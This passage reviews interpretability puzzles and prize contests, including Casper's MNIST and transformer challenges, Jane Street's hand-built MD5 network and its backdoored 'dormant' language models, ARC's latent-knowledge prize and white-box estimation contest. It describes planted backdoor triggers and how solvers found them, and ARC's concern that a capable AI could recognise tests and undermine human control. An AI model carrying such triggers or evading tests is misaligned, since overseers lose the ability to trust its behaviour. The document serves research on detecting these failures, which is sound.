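Acelas thought that someone with basic training could finish the palindrome challenge in a weekend. It is unclear how many people entered any of the three challenges or whether anyone solved the harder ones, so nobody can tell whether the challenges were too hard, too little known, or less attractive than puzzles whose solutions are published at the end of the month.

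### Who sends in a solution

McDougall's series has slightly better records, but they include no totals. The addition puzzle drew fewer strong solutions than the one before it, which McDougall attributed to its difficulty. The November post reports that the sorting puzzle, which McDougall had designed to be easier, then drew more submissions than any earlier puzzle. The lower difficulty probably explains the jump, although publicity or a growing audience could have contributed. McDougall also began giving hints during the month and put less emphasis on the competition so that more people could take part.

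If difficulty was the reason, some people who could solve the sorting puzzle probably gave up on the addition puzzle or decided not to try it. They submitted nothing, so anyone who read only the winning September entries would overestimate how much the puzzle helped the people who attempted it.

A good solution shows that its author used certain skills. To explain the counting network, for example, Enouen had to design careful ablations and follow vectors from one layer to the next. It is harder to tell from a solution when its author acquired those skills. Arditi, whom McDougall had already named joint winner in August, sent the best entry in September. The first puzzle may have helped with the second, or Arditi may have been very good at this from the start.

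One beginner's result is a little more informative. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle Submission* reports a podium place by a solver who had never attempted such a puzzle before, so practice on earlier puzzles cannot explain it. The solver must have already had most of the necessary skill or learned it quickly while working on this one, and the submission does not show which.

Setters could find out more with little effort. They could count how many people open a notebook and how many send something back, and ask those who stop where they got stuck. To measure learning, they could give newcomers a small unfamiliar network to explain before their first puzzle and a comparable one a few months later. They could give the same two networks to people who spend those months on something else.

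## Harder puzzles that tested the methods as well as the solver

Solvers of the monthly puzzles know what task each network performs and have to work out how. In February 2023, a few months before that series began, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, posed two challenges in which the task was also secret. Casper explained in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers in the field often picked problems that suited their tools, which made it hard to tell how good the tools were. A problem they hadn't chosen would be a fairer test. To win, entrants had to find the rule behind the training labels and explain, with evidence, how the network applied it.

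### An image classifier with a secret rule

For the first challenge, Casper made up a rule that divided MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, into two classes of roughly equal size. A small network trained on these labels classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn started on both challenges at a hackathon and were the first to solve them.

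They began near the output, where the network has reduced each image to the activations of 200 neurons. They plotted these in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points are most spread out. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms, which suggested that an image could get into class 1 in two ways.

Next they generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron. Many looked like a handwritten 1 or a photographic negative of a 1. Casper had published a picture of a 1 as a hint, and it was at the far end of one arm. The image at the far end of the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them. But the negative of the hint picture fell on that second arm when they gave it to the network.

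Let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i in an image, from 0 to 1, and cᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the hint picture. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn scored each image by

S = Σᵢ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½).

Images with a high score (like the 1) or a low score (like its negative) went into class 1, and those in between went into class 0. This rule matched the network's classification on 96.2% of images.

Casper had used a different formula. The secret rule added up the differences in brightness between an image and the hint picture, and put images with a small or a large total in class 1. The two rules are nearly equivalent. If every pixel of the hint picture is pure black or pure white, then

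Σᵢ |xᵢ − cᵢ| = Σᵢ cᵢ − 2S.

The first term on the right is the same for every image, so a high score always means a small difference. The real picture has some grey pixels, which makes the match slightly imperfect.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn still had to show how the network did this. They proposed that 48 of the 200 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful. Their first ablation test misled them because it set the 31 "anti-detectors" to zero, which was not those neurons' resting level, and this pushed almost every image into class 1. They then set each neuron to its lowest value in the data. Disabling the anti-detectors this way reduced performance to chance on images resembling the negative and barely affected it on images resembling the 1. Disabling the detectors did the reverse.

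### Causal scrubbing

They also applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which the nonprofit Redwood Research had introduced in 2022. Any explanation of a network implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part. Causal scrubbing replaces that part's activation with its activation on another input that differs only in those ways, and checks whether the output stays the same. In the counting puzzle, for example, one head supposedly registers only whether the row contains a b. If so, a researcher could swap in that head's output from any other row with a b, and the network should still give the right count.

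For the image classifier, the swaps worked as follows:

- A useless neuron got its activation from a randomly chosen image.
- A detector that should have been inactive got its activation from any other image on which it should have been inactive.
- A detector that should have been active got its activation from an image with nearly the same score S.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made all these swaps at once, so the neurons were reacting to a mix of images. The network still gave its original answer 93% to 94% of the time. If the swaps had ignored the explanation, the figure would be near 50%, because the classes are about equal in size. The explanation therefore captures most of what the network does, but misses whatever decides the remaining 6% or so.

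Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability but regretted giving the hint picture, because it had allowed one person to find the labelling rule just by playing with the model, without any interpretability. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. If entrants had only needed to state the rule, that person's entry would have looked as good as theirs. Requiring an explanation showed the difference, but it meant an expert had to read each entry.

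### A rule the network never learned

The second network is a one-layer transformer that receives two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and labels the pair 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it got about 97% of the other half right. The secret rule keeps a running total z, which starts at 0:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5.
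4. If x + y < 133 and z is now below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if z ends up negative and 1 otherwise.

When x is 30, step 3 contributes −1, because 30^1.5 rounds down to 164, which leaves a remainder of 4. If y is 20, step 1 adds nothing, since 200√20 is about 894 and x² is 900. Step 2 subtracts 2, so z is −3 and the label is 0. If y is 21, 200√21 is about 917, so step 1 adds 3. Step 2 still subtracts 2, so z is 0 and the label is 1. A network could get this whole row right without calculating a square root, by storing that the label changes between y = 20 and y = 21.

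Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network does something like this. When they fixed every attention head's pattern at its average, 92.9% of the answers stayed the same, so they set attention aside and studied the simplified network. There, x and y each contribute a stored amount to two totals, and the label is 1 if both totals are high enough:

f₁(x) + g₁(y) > t₁ and f₂(x) + g₂(y) > t₂.

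Each of f₁, g₁, f₂ and g₂ is just a list with one number for every possible input. These four lists and two thresholds reproduced 91.5% of the full network's answers, so the network had largely memorised a compressed picture of the labels. Causal scrubbing also supported this account. With every permitted swap in place, the full network's accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 94.1%.

They could not give Casper the secret rule. They argued that nobody could realistically recover it from the weights, because the network had never learned it. Casper declared the challenge solved, with a caveat. Refusing would have been defensible, because one of the challenge's main aims was to show how hard it is to recover such a rule, but Casper found the solution too thorough to reject.

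The asterisk matters for anyone who hopes to learn new science by studying networks trained on scientific data. If a network has memorised its examples and filled in the gaps between them, even a perfect account of how it works will not contain the law that produced the data. In this challenge, a correct explanation of the network could still fail to reveal the secret rule, so an automatic scorer that compared entries with the rule would have failed the best one.

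The two researchers needed about 24 working hours to get the basic solutions, and Heimersheim spent a couple more days on tests and writing. Casper had expected the challenges to last longer. Several other people who tried them got in touch to say they were stuck.

### A second explanation of the same network

It still bothered Casper that the solution did not explain why the transformer made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between the two labels. Later in 2023, another researcher spent about a month on the same network and came to a different view of it.

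This researcher argued that the network has a coherent algorithm after all. For a fixed x, the labels follow one of six patterns as y increases, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. The network identifies which pattern belongs to x and then roughly locates the points where the label changes. The sum of four of its 1,024 neurons matched 98.7% of its answers.

Attention also mattered. Fixing every head at its average preserved 92.9% of the answers, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found, but leaving one head free raised this to 97.1%, and leaving two free to 98.9%. After the attention step, a simple statistical model could recover x from the activations every time, but y only 78% of the time. A network with an imprecise record of y would be expected to misjudge the exact point where a label changes, which partly answers Casper's question.

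The two explanations are more alike than they seem, because in both the network stores approximate boundaries instead of computing the formula. They differ mainly on whether attention is useful. Attention affects only a small share of the answers, so an explanation that ignores it can still score well in causal scrubbing. The later researcher pointed out that if the new explanation was right and the old one wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to catch the error.

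The new account also has weaknesses. Its author picked the four neurons deliberately and ran no comparable test of the whole explanation. The author built a similar transformer by hand that applies the secret rule perfectly, but this shows only that such an algorithm is possible, not that the trained network uses it. Casper welcomed the second analysis and donated another $500 to charity for it.

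### A network built by hand

In February 2025 Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network whose designers had chosen the weights themselves instead of training it. The network takes a short text and returns 0 for almost anything, including the example on the puzzle page, "vegetable dog". Jane Street provided the complete file, advised solvers to start with the last two layers, and asked them to get in touch if they figured out what the network did. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) counts 2,721 layers of weights.

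The firm later described how one solver, a final-year university student named Alex, worked through it. His roommate had given up after two nights. Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, which doesn't happen in ordinary training, and that the last layers had a threefold structure. For each of 16 numbers v, they compute

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where x is a fixed target value. With x = 5, the results are:

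| v | ReLU(v − 6) | ReLU(v − 5) | ReLU(v − 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The expression is 1 when v equals x and 0 for every other whole number, because its three terms are all zero below the target and cancel above it. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all 16 numbers match their targets.

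The usual way of searching for an input doesn't work on this design. It follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the output. If v is 200 and the target is 5, moving v to 199 still gives 0, so the gradient doesn't show which way to go.

Alex knew what result the network checked for but not which text would produce it. He turned the network into a huge system of equations and conditions and ran a solver program on it, but the solver didn't finish. So he shrank the problem. Most of the nodes in about 1,500 layers only passed a number on, and he merged those with their neighbours. He removed ReLUs whose inputs could never be negative, since they have no effect, and combined neurons that did identical calculations. These changes cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

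Alex then worked out the range of values each node could take, one layer at a time. Suppose a and b can each be only 0 or 1. Then a node that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Many nodes had ranges this narrow, which let him switch to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The solver got from 200,000 variables down to 20,000 in a day before it too got stuck.

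After many days of this, Alex considered how the puzzle had been designed. The solver would probably have worked on a network with random weights, so someone must have deliberately hidden a function that is hard to run backwards. The best-known functions of this kind are hash functions, which turn a text into a number of fixed length. The layer widths also repeated in a cycle, as they would if the network performed the same operation repeatedly. Alex fed in some text, calculated several common hashes of it with other software, and compared them with the activations near the end of the network. The match was MD5, an old hash function with a 16-byte output.

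Alex did not yet have the text when he got sidetracked by an oddity in the network, which computed the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He suspected that the fault had been put there deliberately to help people solve the puzzle, and he spent two days tracing it. He had Gemini, an AI model, write the steps of MD5 as a program. Then he found the neurons that corresponded to each variable in the program and followed long inputs through the network until its calculation diverged from the program's.

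The network recorded the length of the text incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should occupy two bytes, as 128 + 1 × 256, but the network put all 384 into one byte, which can hold at most 255. When later layers converted this into eight binary digits, the lowest one came out as 130 instead of 0 or 1. Alex had fully explained the error, but this did not help him reverse the hash. When he wrote to Jane Street about it, he learned that the bug was an accident.

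The firm encouraged him to try once more. The designers had made the text easy to guess, with small hints that it was two lower-case English words separated by a space, such as "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, about 100 million combinations, but the list was too short. He found the answer with a longer list. It was "bitter lesson", which is also the title of a well-known essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton on how brute computation tends to beat human cleverness.

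### What would work on a trained network

Several of Alex's steps would carry over to a network that had learned from data. He began at the output and asked what would make it positive, much as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had begun with the classifier's last neurons. His most transferable step was to investigate the bug by searching the activations for a candidate algorithm's intermediate values until he found exactly where the network departed from it. Researchers can test an idea about a language model in the same way, although its activations will rarely match an algorithm's variables so neatly.

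The reductions would help much less with trained networks, because they relied on whole-number weights, exact copies and nodes that could only be 0 or 1, and training seldom produces any of these. In a large trained network, the calculated ranges also usually widen from layer to layer until they are of little use.

Other steps worked only because a person had designed the puzzle. Alex could assume that a solution existed, that the hidden function was interesting, and that the answer was short enough to guess. These things can't be assumed about a network shaped only by training. McDougall's addition network, for example, does not use the method taught in school, which a human designer would probably have chosen. Even in Jane Street's puzzle, Alex lost two days by reasoning about the designer, because he assumed that such a strange bug must be there for a purpose.

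Another solver took about a week, including five days spent trying to reverse the function before recognising it as MD5, a known hash. Both solvers' breakthroughs depended partly on general knowledge, since someone excellent at reading networks could still have failed if they had never heard of MD5.

### Shuffled layers and planted triggers

Jane Street followed this with a puzzle about putting the separated layers of a trained network back in order. The network has 48 blocks, each made of an input layer and an output layer, plus one final layer. Solvers got the 97 pieces in no particular order, along with 10,000 examples of the network's predictions. There are about 10¹²² ways to arrange the blocks, so trying them all is impossible.

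Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, found the partners first by using a trace that training leaves in the weights. Each block adds a correction to its input. In a well-trained deep network, a signal should neither grow nor shrink much as it passes through many blocks. If a block worked on a single number and multiplied it by 1 + r, where r varies with the input, this would mean that the average of (1 + r)² is 1. Expanding the square gives

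average of r = −½ × average of r²,

which is negative. A block's correction therefore tends to push slightly against its input. When Park multiplied the weights of an output layer by those of its true partner, the diagonal of the resulting table was mostly negative. For each possible pair, Park divided the size of the diagonal's sum by the overall size of the table. True partners scored at least 1.76 and false ones at most 0.58, so the two groups did not overlap.

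To order the blocks, Park sorted them by the size of their output weights and then swapped neighbours whenever this reduced the error. After 72 swaps, the error was zero. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes another solution, which its author found with extensive help from an AI coding assistant. The pairing method might be useful elsewhere because it depends on how networks learn. But a solver can reassemble a network perfectly without understanding it, and Park never found out what this one predicts or what its data mean.

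A third puzzle, in early 2026, was closer to a real safety problem. Jane Street released a small warm-up language model and three models with 671 billion weights each, all with backdoors, and asked people to find the triggers. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up's backdoor, three fully identified the one in the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) puts the number of entrants at about 100.

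The warm-up's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio, 1.618…, in English. Its creators found that it often responded to any mention of pi. One way to discover the behaviour was to exaggerate whatever the backdoor training had changed:

W(α) = W_original + α(W_backdoored − W_original).

Setting α = 1 gives the backdoored model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that at about α = 5 the model began reciting the golden ratio without any trigger.

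The same solver found the backdoor in the first large model on the last day, after weeks of unsuccessful work with prompts and activations. The solver compared the model's weights with those of the original model to find which tokens the changed parts responded to most strongly. Many of these tokens contained the letter O or a full stop, so the solver, with help from an AI model, made grids of those two symbols. The backdoored model treated each grid as a board in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and computed the next board. It stopped doing this when the solver replaced the O's with X's. The second large model treated the grids only as drawings.

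Adam Kruger had found the same tokens but dismissed them as noise. In March 2026 Kruger announced solutions to all three large models, including "Current date: October 2025" as the first model's trigger. Like Alex, Kruger had tried to reason from the setters' intentions, and had even studied the interests listed on one creator's website. Jane Street announced the results in May, and all of Kruger's answers were wrong. Kruger left the original post up and added a correction saying that the signal had been in the filtered-out data.

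Kruger had run more than 5,000 tests. If one harmless prompt in a thousand makes a model behave strangely, that many tests will turn up about five strange results, and a person looking for a backdoor is likely to mistake them for evidence of one. Jane Street reported several common false alarms. For example, many entrants found that "hello claude" made the large models identify themselves as Claude, a model from another company, but this had nothing to do with the backdoors.

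More careful entrants also went wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* searched for inputs that would make the first large model repeat "ODE" endlessly. Similar searches failed on the original model and with another model's supposed target, which somewhat reassured the two entrants, though they remained unsure of this answer. These controls suggested that the behaviour was specific to the model, but could not show that anyone had planted it. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* found a repeatable change in how the first model handled passwords and tested it by altering one detail at a time. It claimed only that the change might be a backdoor, and it was not the intended one. None of these entrants could have been sure without the official answers.

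### Puzzles as a recruiting tool

Jane Street uses its puzzles to attract applicants. It told readers that anyone who could solve the hand-built network had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm, and invited them to apply. One solver reported reaching the final round of interviews for a research job but not getting an offer. *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC*, a Jane Street puzzle from August 2026, involves working out what a computer chip does from its physical layout and ends with a description of the firm's hardware team.

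An employer and a teacher want different things from a puzzle. Jane Street was pleased that its hand-built network was solvable but hard enough that the firm wasn't flooded with answers. McDougall made the sorting puzzle easier so that more people would finish it. The firm's puzzles let strong solvers stand out, but someone who stops after two nights, like Alex's roommate, doesn't learn what went wrong until the solution appears. For the hand-built network, that took about a year.

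## Open problem lists and prize problems: what they produced

Jane Street could eventually tell its solvers whether they were right, which nobody can do for an open problem. The evidence on lists and prizes therefore mostly shows which problems people chose, what they sent in and what the organisers paid for.

### Nanda's list for beginners

*200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared as a series of posts starting in December 2022, with an introduction, a guide to getting started and one post for each of nine areas. Nanda graded the problems from A, for beginners, to D. One A problem is to train a small network to sort lists and explain how it sorts them. Five-digit addition is graded B. One C problem is to find out how GPT models store phone numbers they have memorised. One D problem is to find out whether models seem to improve smoothly with scale only because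 many small, sudden jumps average out.

Some of the easier problems include a first step. For example, researchers at Redwood had worked out how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "John gave a bottle of milk to". One A problem is to check whether a set of similar models from Stanford does this in the same way, and its description says that Redwood's code should work almost unchanged.

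Nanda also warned newcomers that it is very easy to tell a beautiful story about a model that is really doing something boring. As a safeguard, he suggested guessing what a neuron responds to, then trying to disprove the guess by writing some texts that should activate the neuron and some that should not.

### Who took up the problems

A public tracker of the list splits it into 339 problems. Readers can add links to finished work or put their names beside a problem they are working on. Counting the names gives a rough idea of which problems people chose.

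| Area | A | B | C | D | Total | With a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Mechanisms in real language models | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| Networks trained on algorithms | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 33 | 2 |
| Superposition | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 45 | 6 |
| Changes during training | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 | 38 | 0 |
| Techniques and tools | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 | 59 | 0 |
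| Image models | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| What neurons respond to | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| All | 64 | 169 | 91 | 15 | 339 | 12 |

People signed up for 12 of the 339 problems, or 3.5%. Difficulty seems to have made little difference, with sign-ups for 3 of the 64 A problems, 6 of the 169 B problems and 3 of the 91 C problems. Nobody signed up for any of the 15 D problems, but at the overall rate only about half a sign-up would be expected. Superposition problems drew the most sign-ups, mainly because one person, Kunvar, took on five of them. One of the five led to a post on whether dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, gives individual neurons a special role.

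The true uptake must have been higher, because the count misses finished work that the tracker records only as a link, and many people never entered their work in the tracker. McDougall's puzzles of autumn 2023 covered five-digit addition and sorting, yet neither problem has a name beside it in the tracker. Another problem, graded C, is to find cases where causal scrubbing fails. The researcher who spent a month on Casper's transformer may have found one while working on that separate challenge.

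Papers are even harder to trace to the list, since authors don't have to say where they found a question. A paper on a listed problem might also have appeared without the list, because other researchers could have thought of the same problem themselves.

### How the list aged

Parts of the list became outdated within months. Many of the 63 problems about what neurons respond to rely on Neuroscope, Nanda's tool for browsing the texts that most activate a neuron. In 2023 Nanda told an audience that OpenAI had just released a better tool.

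By 2024 the bigger problem was that methods had changed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own list that year because Nanda's was over a year and a half old and many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier of research. Apollo's list opens with many ideas about sparse autoencoders and related methods. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. None of the 339 problems in the tracker mentions sparse autoencoders.

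While planning its next projects, Apollo's interpretability team came up with more ideas than it could pursue. Its published list gives the first name of the person who suggested each idea, and the team invited readers to get in touch. Some ideas are as concrete as Nanda's. One is to write ordinary Python code for every pattern that can be found in the weights of a tiny language model, then compare how well the code and the model predict text. Others are much less developed, such as investigating whether models spread a single concept over several layers and working out precisely what that would mean.

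Lee Sharkey, whose name is beside many of Apollo's ideas, later led the 2025 review of open problems, which has 29 authors. The review covers the field's methods, possible uses and relation to policy. Nanda's list gives beginners a task and often a first step, whereas the review describes gaps in the field's knowledge and leaves readers to design their own tasks. Designing a task takes research taste, which beginners are still trying to acquire.

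The two kinds of list also need different measures of success. A beginners' list has at least partly succeeded if newcomers finish problems from it. Progress on a gap named in the review would be weak evidence of the review's influence, because many of its authors were presumably already working on those gaps.

### A contest about what an AI system knows

Prize organisers at least have to record the entries they receive. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check it.

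ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch on camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the people will see nothing wrong, but the system may have detected the theft. To find out, they could train a "reporter", a second network that reads the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer.

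In training, a reporter that translates what the system knows would do as well as one that predicts and reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two give different answers only when the person is mistaken, and in those cases nobody can supply the right answer for training. The problem is to find a training method that reliably produces the first kind.

ARC received 197 written proposals and tried to think of a situation in which each would produce the wrong reporter. No proposal solved the problem, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

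This format is expensive to run. ARC paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, and people who understood the problem had to read all of them. In return, ARC learned how nearly 200 proposals dealt with a difficult argument, including the 141 that won nothing. But it announced the results in March 2022, within weeks of the deadline, which was too early to show whether anyone stayed in the field. Even a list of winners who later became alignment researchers would have the same selection effect as MATS's employment figures.

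### Ten weights that ARC could explain

Four years later, in January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of problems with a much clearer standard of success. It contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC more or less fully understands the networks with up to 32 weights that it has studied closely. It put substantial effort into one with 432 weights but could not fully explain it.

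ARC's standard is that anyone who understands a network should be able to work out its accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate.

The simplest network in ARC's walk-through has ten weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to say which position holds the second-largest, which with two numbers is just the smaller. It has two neurons, p and q, which serve as its memory. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, and this is the easier one to follow. After the first number,

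p = ReLU(x₀) and q = ReLU(−x₀).

One of these is always zero, and p − q is always x₀. When the second number arrives, the network updates both neurons:

p′ = ReLU(x₁ − p + q) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)

q′ = ReLU(−x₁ + p − q) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The first position gets the score p′ − q′, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the second gets the opposite. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

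The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off. The difference between its two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ depend on which ReLUs are active. If every possible pair of inputs is a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, ARC could show from the weights that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer switches from one position to the other. There a₀ and a₁ would have to be exactly equal for the network to switch in the right place. They agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

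The network therefore switches along a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048 instead of 1. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by a small amount ε turns the line by ε/2 radians, so this line is off by 1/4,096 of a radian. It is off in both wedges, which makes 1/2,048 in total, out of 2π radians in a full circle. The test numbers come from a normal distribution, for which every direction on the plane is equally likely. The share of wrong answers is therefore

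(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000,

very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Someone testing the network on 13,000 random pairs would expect to see a single mistake, so it would take tens of thousands of tests to estimate the rate even roughly.

ARC also measures how much coincidence an explanation relies on. It counts each yes-or-no fact about the weights as one bit and an agreement to one part in 2¹¹ as 11 bits. The explanation uses 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights, four comparisons between a₀ and a₁, and two of the close agreements, for a total of 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. ARC regards a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits training used to select the weights, and it thinks 40 plausibly meets that standard.

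### Why 432 weights were too many

ARC essentially checked every wedge. This was already too laborious for the 32-weight network, which has four neurons and takes three numbers as input, so ARC had to use approximate symmetries to shorten the work. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and finds the second-largest 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them all is infeasible for this network.

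ARC looked for recognisable parts instead. One neuron holds m, the largest number before the latest one, as long as that is positive. Another holds ReLU(x − m), the amount by which the latest number x exceeds m. At the next step, the network adds the two:

m + ReLU(x − m) = the larger of m and x.

This is the new maximum. Other neurons each hold the largest number with one particular position left out. If the largest number is in that position, the neuron holds the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

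The trained network uses 16 neurons, and ARC could describe only five of them in this way. Most of the others have too many strong connections to separate into parts. The five descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. ARC could explain a good deal about the network but could not use those explanations to estimate the 95.3% well.

ARC set a challenge, with no prize money, to find a method that estimates the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computing. To stop a lucky guess from winning, ARC suggested checking the method on many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

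Two readers soon posted partial solutions. One found that the activations of four neurons closely follow a weighted sum of the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. This reader acknowledged that this finding was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard.

The other reader set every input except the two largest to zero, which raised accuracy to 100% and made the patterns easier to see. The network's memory moves along a spiral as it processes the sequence, and its angle on the spiral indicates a position in the sequence. A correction about a quarter as large depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

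ARC asked in reply whether the reader could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. It said the reader seemed to be getting close. The reader then worked out which ReLUs are active in each situation, which reduces the calculation to ordinary matrix multiplication. The reader was not sure this was what ARC had asked for.

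Both readers had reached the kind of explanation that would have done well in a monthly puzzle. ARC's question showed the second reader exactly what was still missing, much as a supervisor would. Such feedback is valuable to someone working alone on an unsolved problem, but it took an expert's time.

### Turning the question into a contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd opened a contest on an easier version of the same task. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, people may one day need to know whether a very capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many test cases may not reveal this, because it may recognise them as tests. ARC hopes to get the answer from the weights instead.

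The contest uses untrained networks, whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. If researchers can handle untrained networks, they can then try to work out how each step of training changes the answer, which Hilton expects to be much harder. ARC said its earlier prize problems had been either more educational or less central to its research.

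Each contestant's program has to predict the average activation of every neuron in the last layer over random inputs. This is easy for the first layer. The inputs come from a normal distribution, so the weighted sum that enters a neuron is also normal, with mean zero and some standard deviation σ. The average after the ReLU is

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

From the second layer on, the sums are no longer exactly normally distributed. ARC's own method tracks the mean, the variance and finer details of the distribution's shape from layer to layer. For wide networks, it beats sampling (running the network on random inputs), but its errors grow with depth.

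AIcrowd scores each program on many networks by

mean squared error × max(f, C/B),

where C is the amount of computing the program uses, B is the budget and f is a minimum that stops very cheap but inaccurate programs from winning. Lower is better. The budget is enough to run a network on roughly 65,000 inputs, counting two operations for every weight. The organisers' reference values took about 15,000 times as much computing, or about a billion inputs.

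The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and added $50,000 in prizes to the $100,000 planned for the next phase (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). ARC encouraged contestants to use AI models as much as they liked and did not require them to understand the resulting code.

### Sampling wins a round

ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether. In the warm-up, the leading programs did build on ARC's own approach. But with 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

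*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), an AI-assisted survey of the entrants' write-ups, explains how they improved on plain sampling. In these networks, doubling the input doubles every activation, so entrants could deal with the length of an input exactly and only had to sample its direction. They spread the directions as evenly as possible instead of picking them at random. At least four teams arrived at the same set of 66,048 directions, which comes from coding theory.

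By one entrant's calculation, plain sampling within the budget gives a mean squared error of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The best documented program achieved about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a quarter of that. Five entrants separately found that methods like ARC's gave little improvement at this depth. One measured the gain from ARC's more elaborate version and found that it fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32.

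For Phase 2, the organisers used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, explicitly to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This is reasonable, since they want to develop those methods, but if such a method wins, it will have won on networks chosen to suit it, and the result will be weaker evidence of which approach is better in general.

The organisers also tightened the rules for Phase 2. In Phase 1, contestants could do calculations outside the official counting software, with a penalty. Phase 2 bans this and cuts each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10. Two entries at the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard had errors far lower than any published technique could explain. They disappeared from the leaderboard when AIcrowd rescored the submissions.

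Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and one contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of early December, neither phase's final results appear to be public. Contestants could submit repeatedly against the networks used for the Phase 1 leaderboard, but the prizes depend on a fresh set of networks, so the rankings may change.

### Prizes for scores and prizes for ideas

Most of the prize money goes to the best scores, but each phase also has a prize for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or carefully tuned constants, though these can do very well on the leaderboard.

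Competing on score gives teams a reason to keep their methods secret until the end, whereas the ideas prize requires them to write their methods up. One contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, but almost none of those had a public explanation.

The work people did publish was useful to others. One late entrant, pranay212, combined an even set of directions with another team's technique for identifying neurons that are almost always on or off and so need little or no sampling. This reduced the best published error by 29%, and pranay212 credited the other team. This example is the clearest evidence from any of these lists or prizes that one participant built on another's work.

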